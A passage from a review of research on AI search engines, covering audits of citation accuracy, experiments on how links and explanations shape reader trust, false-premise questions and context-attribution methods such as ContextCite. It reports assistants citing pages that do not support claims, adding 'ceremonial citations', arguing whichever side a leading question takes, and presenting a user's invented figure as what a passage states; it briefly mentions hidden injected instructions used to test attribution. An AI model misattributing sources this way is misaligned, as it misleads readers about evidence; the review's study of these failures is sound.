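The first two columns cover only the debate questions. An answer is one-sided if it does not include sentences on both sides of the debate, and overconfident if it is one-sided and also has the top rating for confident wording. Neither measure assesses whether the answer is correct. Copilot's long answers were nearly always one-sided but never received the top confidence rating. Among the ordinary search engines, Perplexity did worst on both measures. More than 83% of its answers to debate questions were one-sided and over 90% were very confident, whereas Bing and You.com used less confident wording on such questions. Citation accuracy for these three ranged from 40% to 68%. Deep research seems to have moderated the tone of the answers more than their content.

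The debate questions are leading ones, for example "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An engine that gives only one side in response has arguably done what the user asked, but the reader may mistake the answer for a survey of the evidence. When asked why we should ban bottled water, GPT-5's deep research mode argued for a ban, and when asked why we should not, it argued against one, with citations. Someone who asked only one of these questions would have no sign that the engine would also argue the other side. The measure also favours long answers, since a single dissenting sentence is enough for an answer to count as balanced. GPT-5's reports averaged 142 sentences and Gemini's 24.

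Long lists of links were a poor guide to quality. YouChat's deep research mode listed 57 sources per answer on average but cited only a third of them.

Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Copilot's answers averaged 37 sentences, of which 13% were relevant, and the sources supported only 10% of those, or about half a sentence per answer. Yet the same results imply about 11 citations per answer, with about seven (62%) accurate. Averages don't multiply exactly, but this gap is large. The accurate citations might belong to sentences that GPT-5 marked as filler, although GPT-5 was instructed that cited sentences are almost always relevant. GPT-5's deep research mode also has the same score, 87.5%, on three different measures, and Gemini's citation accuracy is 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the table. The finding that unsupported statements were common is more reliable than the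 exact rate for any one product.

### News answers marked by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists judge the answers instead of a model. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. The journalists reviewed 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

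The most common fault was a significant sourcing problem, which affected 31% of answers. This category covers claims that the cited page does not contain, missing links, and false statements about where information came from. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%. Significant accuracy errors affected 20% of answers.

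The wording of the test may have contributed to Gemini's result. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would include. Gemini often credited the broadcaster by name but linked to another site or gave no link. Still, a false "according to NPR" is a serious fault, because it uses the broadcaster's reputation to support a claim that came from somewhere else.

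Reviewers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle described many references as "ceremonial citations", added to give an impression of research. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but used only three. The other six included an article on first-class train seats and one about a mumps outbreak in 2012. Perplexity also found no coverage by the Georgian broadcaster GPB of whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not.

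The reviewers also complained that the assistants, which refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, were overconfident. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this a misconception and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. But two astronauts had just spent nine months on the space station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. This overconfidence is more worrying than the kind in DeepTRACE, because here the reviewers knew the answer was wrong.

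Broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because they want more prominent links and more control over their material. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is suing OpenAI. Broadcasters' journalists may judge small changes to their own stories harshly, but they are also most likely to notice when an assistant alters a quotation, as one did in an answer to the BBC about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham.

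The assistants improved between two BBC reviews, with the share of answers that had a significant problem falling from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The comparison is rough because the BBC changed some of its methods and moved from paid to free versions of some products.

### Which sources the engines choose

A citation can be accurate and still lead to a poor source. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) used the assistants' websites to ask the same four assistants 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment. About 9% of the answers had no citations. The rest linked to 26,266 different pages on 7,675 websites.

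The 25 most cited websites, about 0.3% of the total, received 23.8% of all citations. Government sites took a third of that share and Wikipedia 15%, while news outlets were barely cited. Most other sites were cited only once or twice. The Gini index, which is 0 when every site gets the same number of citations and 1 when one site gets them all, was 0.68. ChatGPT's citations were the most concentrated and Copilot's the least. The audit didn't compare these citations with ordinary search results, so we can't tell from it whether AI search has narrowed the range of sources people see.

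A few heavily cited sites therefore have a lot of influence, but the long list of rarely cited ones may be harder to police. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, and it flagged about 16%. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Nearly all the flagged pages came from outside the top 25 sites. The true share is probably higher, since Pangram missed about 31% of test articles from sites that journalists had linked to AI-generated text and wrongly flagged none of 200 texts by people. A citation to an AI-generated page leads the reader to more text of unknown origin, even if the page is accurate.

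Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these audits, *Verified Misguidance*. They gave 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, all with web search. They could check 761,495 citations. Blogs and social media made up 29.2% of these, company websites 21.1%, official institutions 17.5% and research 8.8%. The share of company websites is high partly because the team deliberately picked subjects in which businesses have something to sell.

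A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each citation from 1 to 5 for how faithfully the sentence reflected the page and for how well that type of source suited the subject. In 30.6% of cases the sentence distorted the page or had no basis in it (a score of 1 or 2), and in 27.1% the type of source was unsuitable. The two faults seldom occurred together. GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of cases but used unsuitable types in only 8.0%, while Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in only 12.3% and used unsuitable types in 30.1%.

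The suitability score depends on the kind of site and the subject, not on what the page contains, so a careful doctor's blog fails on a medical question. Seo and colleagues describe all their failure rates as lower bounds, because most of the pages they couldn't download were on forums. That is reasonable for suitability but doesn't follow for faithfulness, since models may well quote forums as accurately as other sites.

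Two models from the same company usually had similar scores, and the company accounted for 88% to 96% of the differences between models. Seo and colleagues attributed this mainly to the search tool that a company's models share. But those models also share much of their training, including their training in when to cite, and a comparison of five companies can't separate the two causes.

Other audits also found that products cite different sources. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey from July 2026, reports that Vykopal and colleagues rated between 71.4% and 86.3% of cited sources as credible, depending on the assistant and topic. Even Google's products, Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini, share few sources for the same questions, according to an audit by Grossman and colleagues summarised in *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026). The sanctioned and state-run outlets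 discussed in the previous section may therefore appear in one product and not another.

### How far to trust the percentages

Most of these figures depend on a model's judgement of whether a page supports a sentence. In *DeepTRACE*, GPT-5's judgements had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human annotators on 100 cases. If half of those cases had support and GPT-5 erred equally in both directions, it would have agreed with the annotators about 81% of the time. At that error rate, an engine with 90% accurate citations would score about 75%, and a very bad engine would score higher than it should. Seo and colleagues' judge did better, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of at least 0.79.

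The length of the cited passages can also change which model scores higher. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, had four open models cite passages of different lengths from documents they were given. In one comparison, a small Llama model had a higher F1 score than a much larger one (0.54 to 0.40) with two-sentence passages, but a lower score with four-sentence passages. A ranking of products by citation quality may therefore partly reflect how the auditor or the product divides the text.

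Results also depend on how an audit divides the answer. Xu and colleagues found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 very small claims, in an audit that *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) also covers. A sentence that contains three such claims fails a sentence-level test if any one of them lacks support, so the failure rate can be much higher for sentences than for claims. This may explain part of the gap between Xu and colleagues' 11% and the rates in DeepTRACE.

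Difficult questions raise the failure rates, but the size of the effect varies between audits. In the Stanford audit, recall was 47.9% on debate questions and 51.5% overall. The choice of question made more difference in the broadcasters' study, where 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An overall rate such as 45% depends on the mix of questions, so someone who mostly looks up simple facts should expect fewer problems.

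Companies have also replaced most of the models in these tests. The broadcasters tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and even the audits published in 2026 cover models that now have successors. The percentages describe those products at that time and, like the results of the tests on false claims in the previous section, don't form a trend. Newer models may still have the problem, though, since Seo and colleagues found misrepresented sources in more than a quarter of citations three years after the Stanford audit.

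### Why a perfect score would not show dependence

In the Berlin example, the citation was correct, although the page may have had no effect on the answer. An engine could score 100% on both recall and precision even if all its citations were like this.

A real case in Seo and colleagues' data comes close to this. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it faithfully. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and between 80% and 100% of those citations failed the faithfulness test. These models probably didn't get the conclusion from the blogs. They may have learned it in training or found it on a page they didn't cite. Better-chosen links would have raised their scores without changing where the conclusion came from.

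An engine can score lower on thoroughness for citing honestly. If three of the listed pages give the lighthouse's date and the model took it from one of them, citing that page alone accurately reports where the date came from, but DeepTRACE would credit the engine with only one of three supporting links.

Influential pages can also go uncited. *From Prompt to Recommendation* notes that Strauss and colleagues distinguished the pages that search-enabled models appeared to visit from those they cited, and that the displayed citations are an incomplete record of what the software retrieved.

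The two reports on bottled water are better evidence of dependence than any of the citation scores. Only the wording of the question differed between them, and their arguments supported opposite sides. A single pair is limited evidence, but it compares answers after a change in one input, as a test of dependence requires.

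## What citations and explanations do to readers

Unlike the auditors in the previous section, many readers never open the cited pages, so a citation may affect them mainly by being there. Researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to see the same answers with or without links or explanations. In some experiments, these additions made readers trust the answers more even when the answers were wrong, but in others they helped readers catch mistakes.

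Researchers use "overreliance" to mean accepting wrong answers. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. To measure either, an experiment has to include answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong and record whether people accept them. The two experiments that deal most directly with trust in citations did not do this.

### Trust in answers with links

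The larger of the two is from Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). In March and April 2024 they showed 4,927 American adults nine answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group of 814 saw the answers without links, and another of 785 saw them with links. Participants rated on seven-point scales how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Li and Aral measured trust as the average of the five ratings, with bias reversed.

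Links raised trust by 0.09 points, a small effect given that ratings typically varied by about 1.2 points even after adjustment for people's backgrounds and the subject of the answer. Links also made people slightly more willing to share an answer with a friend.

For some answers, Li and Aral replaced one of the links with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance, and they conclude that references create trust even when they are broken or made up. But any other links in those answers still worked. The experiment therefore shows that people tend to overlook a single bad link, and we can't tell from it how they would react if every link were bad. The margin of error also allows for a fall of about 0.05 points, roughly half of what the links had added. (Two of Google's original answers needed no tampering. The one on how governments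 fight inflation included remedies for deflation and cited an article about deflation.)

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave some readers only irrelevant citations. Each of the 303 participants asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and received answers of up to three sentences. For some participants, the software then searched Google for the text of the answer and attached the top result or the top five. For others, it attached web addresses from earlier participants' questions. Readers saw only numbers in brackets unless they moved the mouse over them. None of the citations, relevant or random, had played any part in producing the answer.

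Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weak. In the regression, the estimated gain was 0.39 points for relevant citations and 0.27 points lower for random ones, which leaves a gain of 0.13. The article reports no overall test of whether that gain differs from zero. A rough calculation from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings gives a standard error of about 0.11, so the gain could be due to chance.

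Participants checked the citations of only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, and they trusted the answers they checked less than the others. Because participants chose whether to check, this doesn't show that checking lowers trust. Some may have checked because they already had doubts, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the result. Participants who found a random address did not become noticeably more suspicious of later answers.

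### Sources and explanations when the answer is wrong

Trusting an answer more because it has links is reasonable if answers with links are more often right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether links help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers gave 308 people eight two-choice questions each, along with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. An explanation here means details supporting the answer, which may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at it.

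| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong, so participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when the answers came without explanations or sources. Explanations made participants more likely to accept both kinds of answer. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Even with sources, more than two thirds accepted the wrong answers.

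Whether sources or an explanation works better depends on how often the assistant is wrong. When half the answers were wrong, people ended up correct 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 47.7% with an explanation alone. If nine answers in ten were right, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the explanation would work better, at 72.1% to 69.2%, because accepting nearly everything works well when the assistant is reliable. Readers would still do worse with the explanation on the one question in ten that the assistant got wrong.

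The sources in this experiment were unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate. They produced the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT to defend the wrong option, so a reader who opened a link would often find a page that contradicted the answer. But a slanted answer may cite a slanted page that agrees with it, as when Mistral's assistant cited Xinhua for the false story about a petition in Taiwan.

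Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, even people who clicked reached the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. As in Ding and colleagues' experiment, people chose whether to look, so the difference may partly reflect who was more careful.

Some readers caught errors without checking anything outside the answer. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answer said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Since the contradictions arose by accident in just three questions, something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

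### A generated explanation compared with the document

A reader who wants to check an answer against a long document can read the document, search it for relevant passages or ask a model whether the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these options in a study of 162 people, with 54 in each group. Participants judged 15 facts and summaries that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the facts and summaries were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and the third had an explanation written by a model.

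Overall accuracy was similar, between 81% and 86%, but the groups made different mistakes. People accepted 71.5% of the answers with the article, 64.7% with the passages and 86.5% with the explanation. Since 70% of the answers were right, these figures and the accuracy rates imply approximately the following.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Seconds per correct judgement |
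|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 45.8 |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 33.0 |
| Generated explanation | 98% | 60% | 25.4 |

People worked fastest with the explanation but accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as they did with the full article. The explanation also raised their trust in the system that produced the answers, from 4.1 to 5.4 out of 7. The passages saved time too, but people rejected more right answers with them, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain everything they needed. When an answer summarised several parts of an article, people were most accurate with the full article, though its advantage over the passages could be due to chance.

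The instructions probably made the explanations more harmful. Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had told the model to justify the answer. Although the model sometimes objected anyway, participants who thought they were getting an independent check were mostly reading arguments for the answer. Explanations that gave arguments for and against might do less harm. One-sided explanations are still worth studying because chatbots ordinarily argue for their answers when they explain them.

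### Evidence in the same window

Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the evidence easier to reach. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, each with a model's true-or-false verdict and degree of certainty, and could open two documents with a click in the same window. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones.

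The second figure is much lower than the acceptance rates in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Here participants could ask for more research without penalty, whereas Kim and colleagues made people choose an answer. Warren and colleagues gave every group the evidence, so their experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. They randomly varied the explanation. People used 39% of the wrong verdicts when an explanation defended the verdict, 32% when it described the reasons for the model's uncertainty and 36% when there was no real explanation. These differences were not statistically significant, so explanations did not clearly cause overreliance in this setting, where people had the documents at hand.

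Explanations did reduce reading, as 83% of participants without one opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. Warren and colleagues had removed the source names so that people's opinions of particular outlets wouldn't affect the results. Some participants tried to guess how reliable the documents were and took statistics as a good sign, which is a poor test because a slanted article can include figures as easily as a fair one.

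### Showing the steps of a calculation

A calculated figure is easier to trace than an ordinary sentence because software can record the steps that produced it. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that records these steps when it calculates figures from records of visits to an online shop. If it reports that 31.3% of a group of visitors abandoned their shopping carts, the user can point at the number and see which visitors it counted, that 67.3% of them put something in a cart and that 36% reached the checkout. The citation leads to the calculation behind the number, unlike the links in the other experiments.

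In the first of two experiments, 90 people who worked with data rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The average was 0.93 when they saw only the statements, 2.44 when they also saw program code and 2.55 when they saw the steps. All ten statements were correct, so the higher ratings were more accurate, but readers who trusted any statement that came with an explanation would have given the same ratings.

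The second experiment, with 90 new participants, included four wrong statements. Participants rated these statements 1.63 on average with no explanation, 0.03 with code and −2.17 with the steps. However, for the group shown the steps, the system also marked the wrong statements and the conflicting steps in red, and the marks were always right. The result shows that people believe an accurate warning. It doesn't show how well they would have found the errors by reading the steps without the marks, or what they would have done if the system had marked a correct statement in red.

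The group that saw code is more informative because it saw no such marks. Its members were much more doubtful about the wrong statements than people who saw no explanation, even though 16 of the 30 described themselves as beginners at coding or had no experience of it. They also rated correct statements highly (2.40). Seeing the working seems to help at least some readers, though the group's average rating for wrong statements was near zero, which means they were often unsure.

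### Why some designs helped

The designs that helped people catch mistakes gave them material that could contradict the answer, such as an accurate web page, a passage from the original document or the code behind a number. The explanations that misled people gave reasons to believe the answer. A citation that readers don't open gives them nothing to check the answer against, so it can only make the answer look better researched.

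*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of this research, suggests that sources help because they make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it any easier to check. The experiments fit this account, but they don't isolate the effect of easier checking. Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window, and about two thirds of participants opened every one. They also asked participants to evaluate the system, whereas the only evaluation Ding and colleagues asked for was a trust rating. Irons and colleagues excluded data from people who seemed not to have used the supporting material, so their results describe readers who do check.

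Part of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from what they measured. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources led people to accept fewer wrong answers but made them more confident in their own final answers when Theta was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 with nothing added). The same links can help some readers reject an error while making the rest more confident in it. A researcher who measured only confidence would have concluded that sources mislead.

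A general warning is the simplest alternative, but it seems to do little. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which medical students took as much advice from ChatGPT when they saw a notice that it can make mistakes as when they didn't. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, perhaps because readers could use them to decide which answers to check.

### Clicks on Google's summaries

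Outside the laboratory, people open cited pages much less often. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app track them. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to those pages and on 15% of visits to pages without one.

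The 1% is an estimate. Pew Research Center didn't see the pages as users saw them, so it repeated the searches in April and compared the links it found with the next page each person had visited. It collected at most three links per summary, so it would have missed clicks on any others, as well as on links that had disappeared by April. These gaps could make the figure somewhat too low, but they are unlikely to hide a common habit of checking sources.

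A more serious problem with comparing 8% and 15% is that Google shows summaries mostly for longer searches and questions. Someone who types the name of a shop wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg may need only one line of text. People might therefore click less on pages with summaries even if the summaries had no effect.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured how Google's AI summaries affect clicks by hiding them at random. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for up to two weeks. For one group, the extension also hid the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people clicked on average 0.61 ordinary results per search without it and 0.38 with it, a fall of 38%. On other searches,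 the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the summaries caused the difference.

This is good evidence that summaries keep people from visiting other websites, at least on desktop computers. It is less clear what the lost visits would have achieved. Many people who stop at the summary have probably found what they wanted, and a click on an ordinary result isn't necessarily an attempt to check anything. Agarwal and Sen did not measure whether participants ended up with correct information. Participants were about equally satisfied with their searches whether or not they saw summaries, but people who have read a wrong answer may be satisfied too.

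Readers in these studies opened evidence at very different rates. Participants looked at citations for about 10% of answers in Ding and colleagues' experiment and about 26% in Kim and colleagues', while nearly all of Warren and colleagues' participants opened at least some of the documents. The 1% in the browsing records isn't strictly comparable, because it is a share of visits to search pages, many of which gave people no reason to check. Still, a designer who expects readers to behave as they do in a fact-checking experiment will probably overestimate how often they open evidence.

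### Short tasks and long habits

Most of the experiments took 15 to 30 minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers who knew they were in a study. Researchers often told them to judge the answers and sometimes asked them not to search elsewhere. People at home can search wherever they like, but they also have other things to do, and usually nobody asks them whether an answer is right. Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of how people treat wrong answers from real organisations' chatbots in ordinary use.

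Readers may pay less attention with practice. Participants in Li and Aral's experiment who had links spent more time than the other groups on the first three answers, but the difference then shrank. Ding and colleagues found no such decline over ten questions. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens after a year of daily use. Regular users might stop checking because the assistant is usually right, or they might learn which subjects it handles badly. Kim and colleagues' participants had little chance to learn this because nobody told them whether their answers were correct.

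The participants also had little to lose. Someone choosing a medicine or preparing a court filing has a stronger reason to open the source, and may know enough to recognise a bad one. But Kim and colleagues deliberately chose obscure questions, on which people are unlikely to hold strong views. A reader who already agrees with an answer about immigration may have less reason to check it.

These experiments also provide limited evidence about slant. Where they measured mistakes, the questions had known answers, so readers could in principle find an error. Li and Aral used political topics, but they measured trust in the answers, not whether readers' own opinions changed. None of the experiments tested what happens when an answer leaves out one side of a dispute and links to real pages that leave out the same side, so that a reader could check every link and find nothing wrong.

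## Testing which parts of a prompt shaped an answer

Researchers find out how much of an answer came from the question itself by changing the question and asking again, as with the two reports on bottled water. The same approach works for retrieved pages and instructions if the tester can see and edit them. A reader can't learn how much the question shaped an answer by checking its links.

### False premises

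A question has a false presupposition when it takes something untrue for granted. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone whose mother has advanced lymphoma. Her companions have told her that nobody treats the disease at this stage, and the writer asks what to expect. Advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable, but the model's answer described palliative care. Even if everything it said about palliative care was right, the answer would confirm the family's mistaken belief that the disease isn't treated at this stage.

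Zhu and colleagues used language models to write questions like this one, and cancer specialists checked them. On the final 585 questions, no model corrected the false premise more than 30% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo corrected 15.4%, although the specialists had rated its answers to ordinary patients' questions at 4.13 out of 5, so medical knowledge alone doesn't seem to be enough. The team kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions. The models are also now old.

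In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer patients. In each case, the doctor had corrected an assumption instead of answering the question as asked. The researchers tested five models on 100 of these questions. GPT-5 judged whether each answer corrected any false assumption and whether it also gave advice based on that assumption. In one condition, the researchers gave the models a list of the false assumptions in advance.

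| Model | Corrected an assumption | Gave the advice anyway | Gave the advice anyway, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |

The first two percentages for GPT-5 add up to 161, so at least 61 of its 100 answers did both. In one example, which the team altered for privacy, a woman with diabetes and a red, injured toe asks how to take out a splinter. She needs to see a doctor at once. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter if the toe was red, then explained how to remove it. The standard is strict, since any instructions for removing the splinter count as a failure, however strong the warning. Still, the last column suggests that failing to spot the false premise is only part of the problem, because models often built on a premise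 just after reading that it was false.

Models can also wrongly challenge sound questions, which *MedRedFlag* doesn't test. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods for catching false premises generally make this error. When Gemini 3 Flash checked premises about cancer with web search, it rejected 96 of 100 false ones but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. The researchers also read 100 real questions from WildChat and judged that about 13% had a false premise. At that rate, asking the model the question directly gave better results overall than any method of checking premises. The calculation treats both kinds of error as equally serious, which is doubtful in medicine, where false premises may also be more common.

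### Loaded wording

Wording can bias an answer even when the question asserts very little. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) took about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and wrote five requests for each. The mildest is a neutral question about the claim, the next two express growing belief in it, and the strongest is a demand for an article that supports it with citations. Models that reason before answering failed to reject between 26% and 42% of the false claims on average, and between 37% and 70% at the strongest level. With reasoning switched off, the same models were slightly less accurate overall.

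The two strongest levels ask the model to write in favour of the claim, so part of the increase may come from models carrying out the writing task. The resulting article could still mislead people who read it later. The researchers examined 240 answers that supported false claims and found invented evidence in about 12%, almost all of it in reply to these writing requests.

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same summaries of clinical trials with either a positive question, such as "Is X safe for Y?", or a negative one, such as "Is X dangerous for Y?". Another model then judged which way each answer said the evidence pointed. Answers to the positive and negative questions agreed in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice. The effect of the wording is therefore about four percentage points,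 and most of the disagreement came from ordinary variation between runs. The gap grew to 7.7 points in four-turn conversations where the user kept pressing the same view. It could be larger in a live search product, where the wording also affects which pages the software fetches.

A model may also be more likely to accept a user's claim if the claim helps it finish the task. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added invented premises to arithmetic problems. One problem required a total in dollars but gave no prices. When the added premise was that Jones was born in Ohio, a small model replied that there was no financial information. When the added premise was that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplied and answered 42. Across four small models, usable premises like this price made the models 8 to 30 points less likely to object that the question had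 no answer.

As Madiraju acknowledges, it is often reasonable to work from a price that the user supplies. Some answers to questions about a passage of text were more troubling. They introduced the user's invented figure with "The passage states", although the passage contained no such figure, so a reader would attribute the user's claim to the document.

### Removing a passage and answering again

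A removal test applies the same idea to the material that comes with the question. The tester saves the model's answer, deletes one passage from that material, changes nothing else, and runs the model again. If the answer changes, it depended on the passage.

Comparing two generated answers is a crude way to do this. As Yun and colleagues' baseline shows, a model may change its answer when nothing in the context has changed. Most researchers therefore keep the original answer fixed. They feed it to the model with and without the passage and read off its probability each time. The effect of the passage is the difference between the logarithms:

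effect of passage i = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without i, Q)

A tester can measure a passage's effect on an answer by deleting the passage from the context and computing how much the log probability of the original answer falls. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the effect is log 4, or about 1.4. Doing this for every passage in turn is called leave-one-out. The tester can also score one sentence of the answer by using its probability given everything before it.

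Leave-one-out requires running the model once for each passage, which takes a lot of compute when the passages are single sentences. It also doesn't measure how passages act in combination.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many passages at a time, at random, and work out afterwards which deletions mattered. The method has five steps:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
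2. Draw a random subset by keeping or deleting each source with equal chance. Write vⱼ = 1 if source j stays and vⱼ = 0 if it goes.
3. Compute p, the probability of the original answer given only that subset, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, but this quantity, the logit, can take any value, so a straight-line formula suits it better.
4. Repeat for a few dozen subsets and fit a linear model to the results, logit ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d.
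5. Read each weight wⱼ as the score of source j.

The fitting procedure, called LASSO, chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty, λ × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. This makes sense if an answer depends on only a few sentences, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that answers usually do. It also reduces the number of subsets required. If only k of the d sources matter, that number grows roughly with k × log d instead of with d. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

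The researchers evaluated the scores in two ways. First they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Then they drew new random subsets, predicted the effect of each by adding up the scores of the sources it kept, and checked whether the predictions ranked the subsets in the right order. They ran both tests on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three tasks: answering questions from a Wikipedia article, answering questions that draw on several documents, and summarising news. With scores computed from 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning.

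Both measures define influence as the effect of deletion, so they test how well the method predicts that effect. In another experiment, the researchers knew which part of the context had shaped the response because they had hidden instructions there that took control of it. They then checked whether ContextCite gave those instructions the highest score. The article's main text reports that it did so more than 95% of the time, while the detailed results range from 85% to about 99% depending on the model and the type of attack. This is strong evidence that ContextCite can identify instructions that dominate an answer. A page that only slightly changes the answer would be harder to detect.

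Deletion can also change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence changes "He" from Charlie to John. The method may also miss indirect influence. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the method may find no source for the age, because the model could work it out from the birth year it had just written.

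### Memory, long conversations and cost

In the Berlin example, the cited page should get a score near zero, because the answer didn't depend on it. But removal tests are poor at telling facts the model remembered from facts it read. Abbas and colleagues checked this with their altered dates, which had shown whether each claim came from memory or from the passages. They measured how well each method's scores separated the two kinds of claim, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed word when it had all the passages and when it had none scored 0.79 on average. They concluded that even this comparison measures what the model knew rather than what it used, and isn't accurate enough to act on.

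*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adds a second score to ContextCite and three similar methods. The new score rises when the model can produce the answer with no context and the passage contributes little, so the user at least gets a warning that the answer may have come from the model's memory.

The original method works less well on long conversations. In one collection that *Tokengeist* (2026) used, the median conversation had 77 sentences, and 64 random subsets were too few to estimate that many weights reliably. *Tokengeist* therefore traced the answer to an earlier turn, then traced that turn to whatever had shaped it, and so on. This improved ContextCite's scores for every model tested, and it addresses the kind of indirect influence that hides the source of the man's age.

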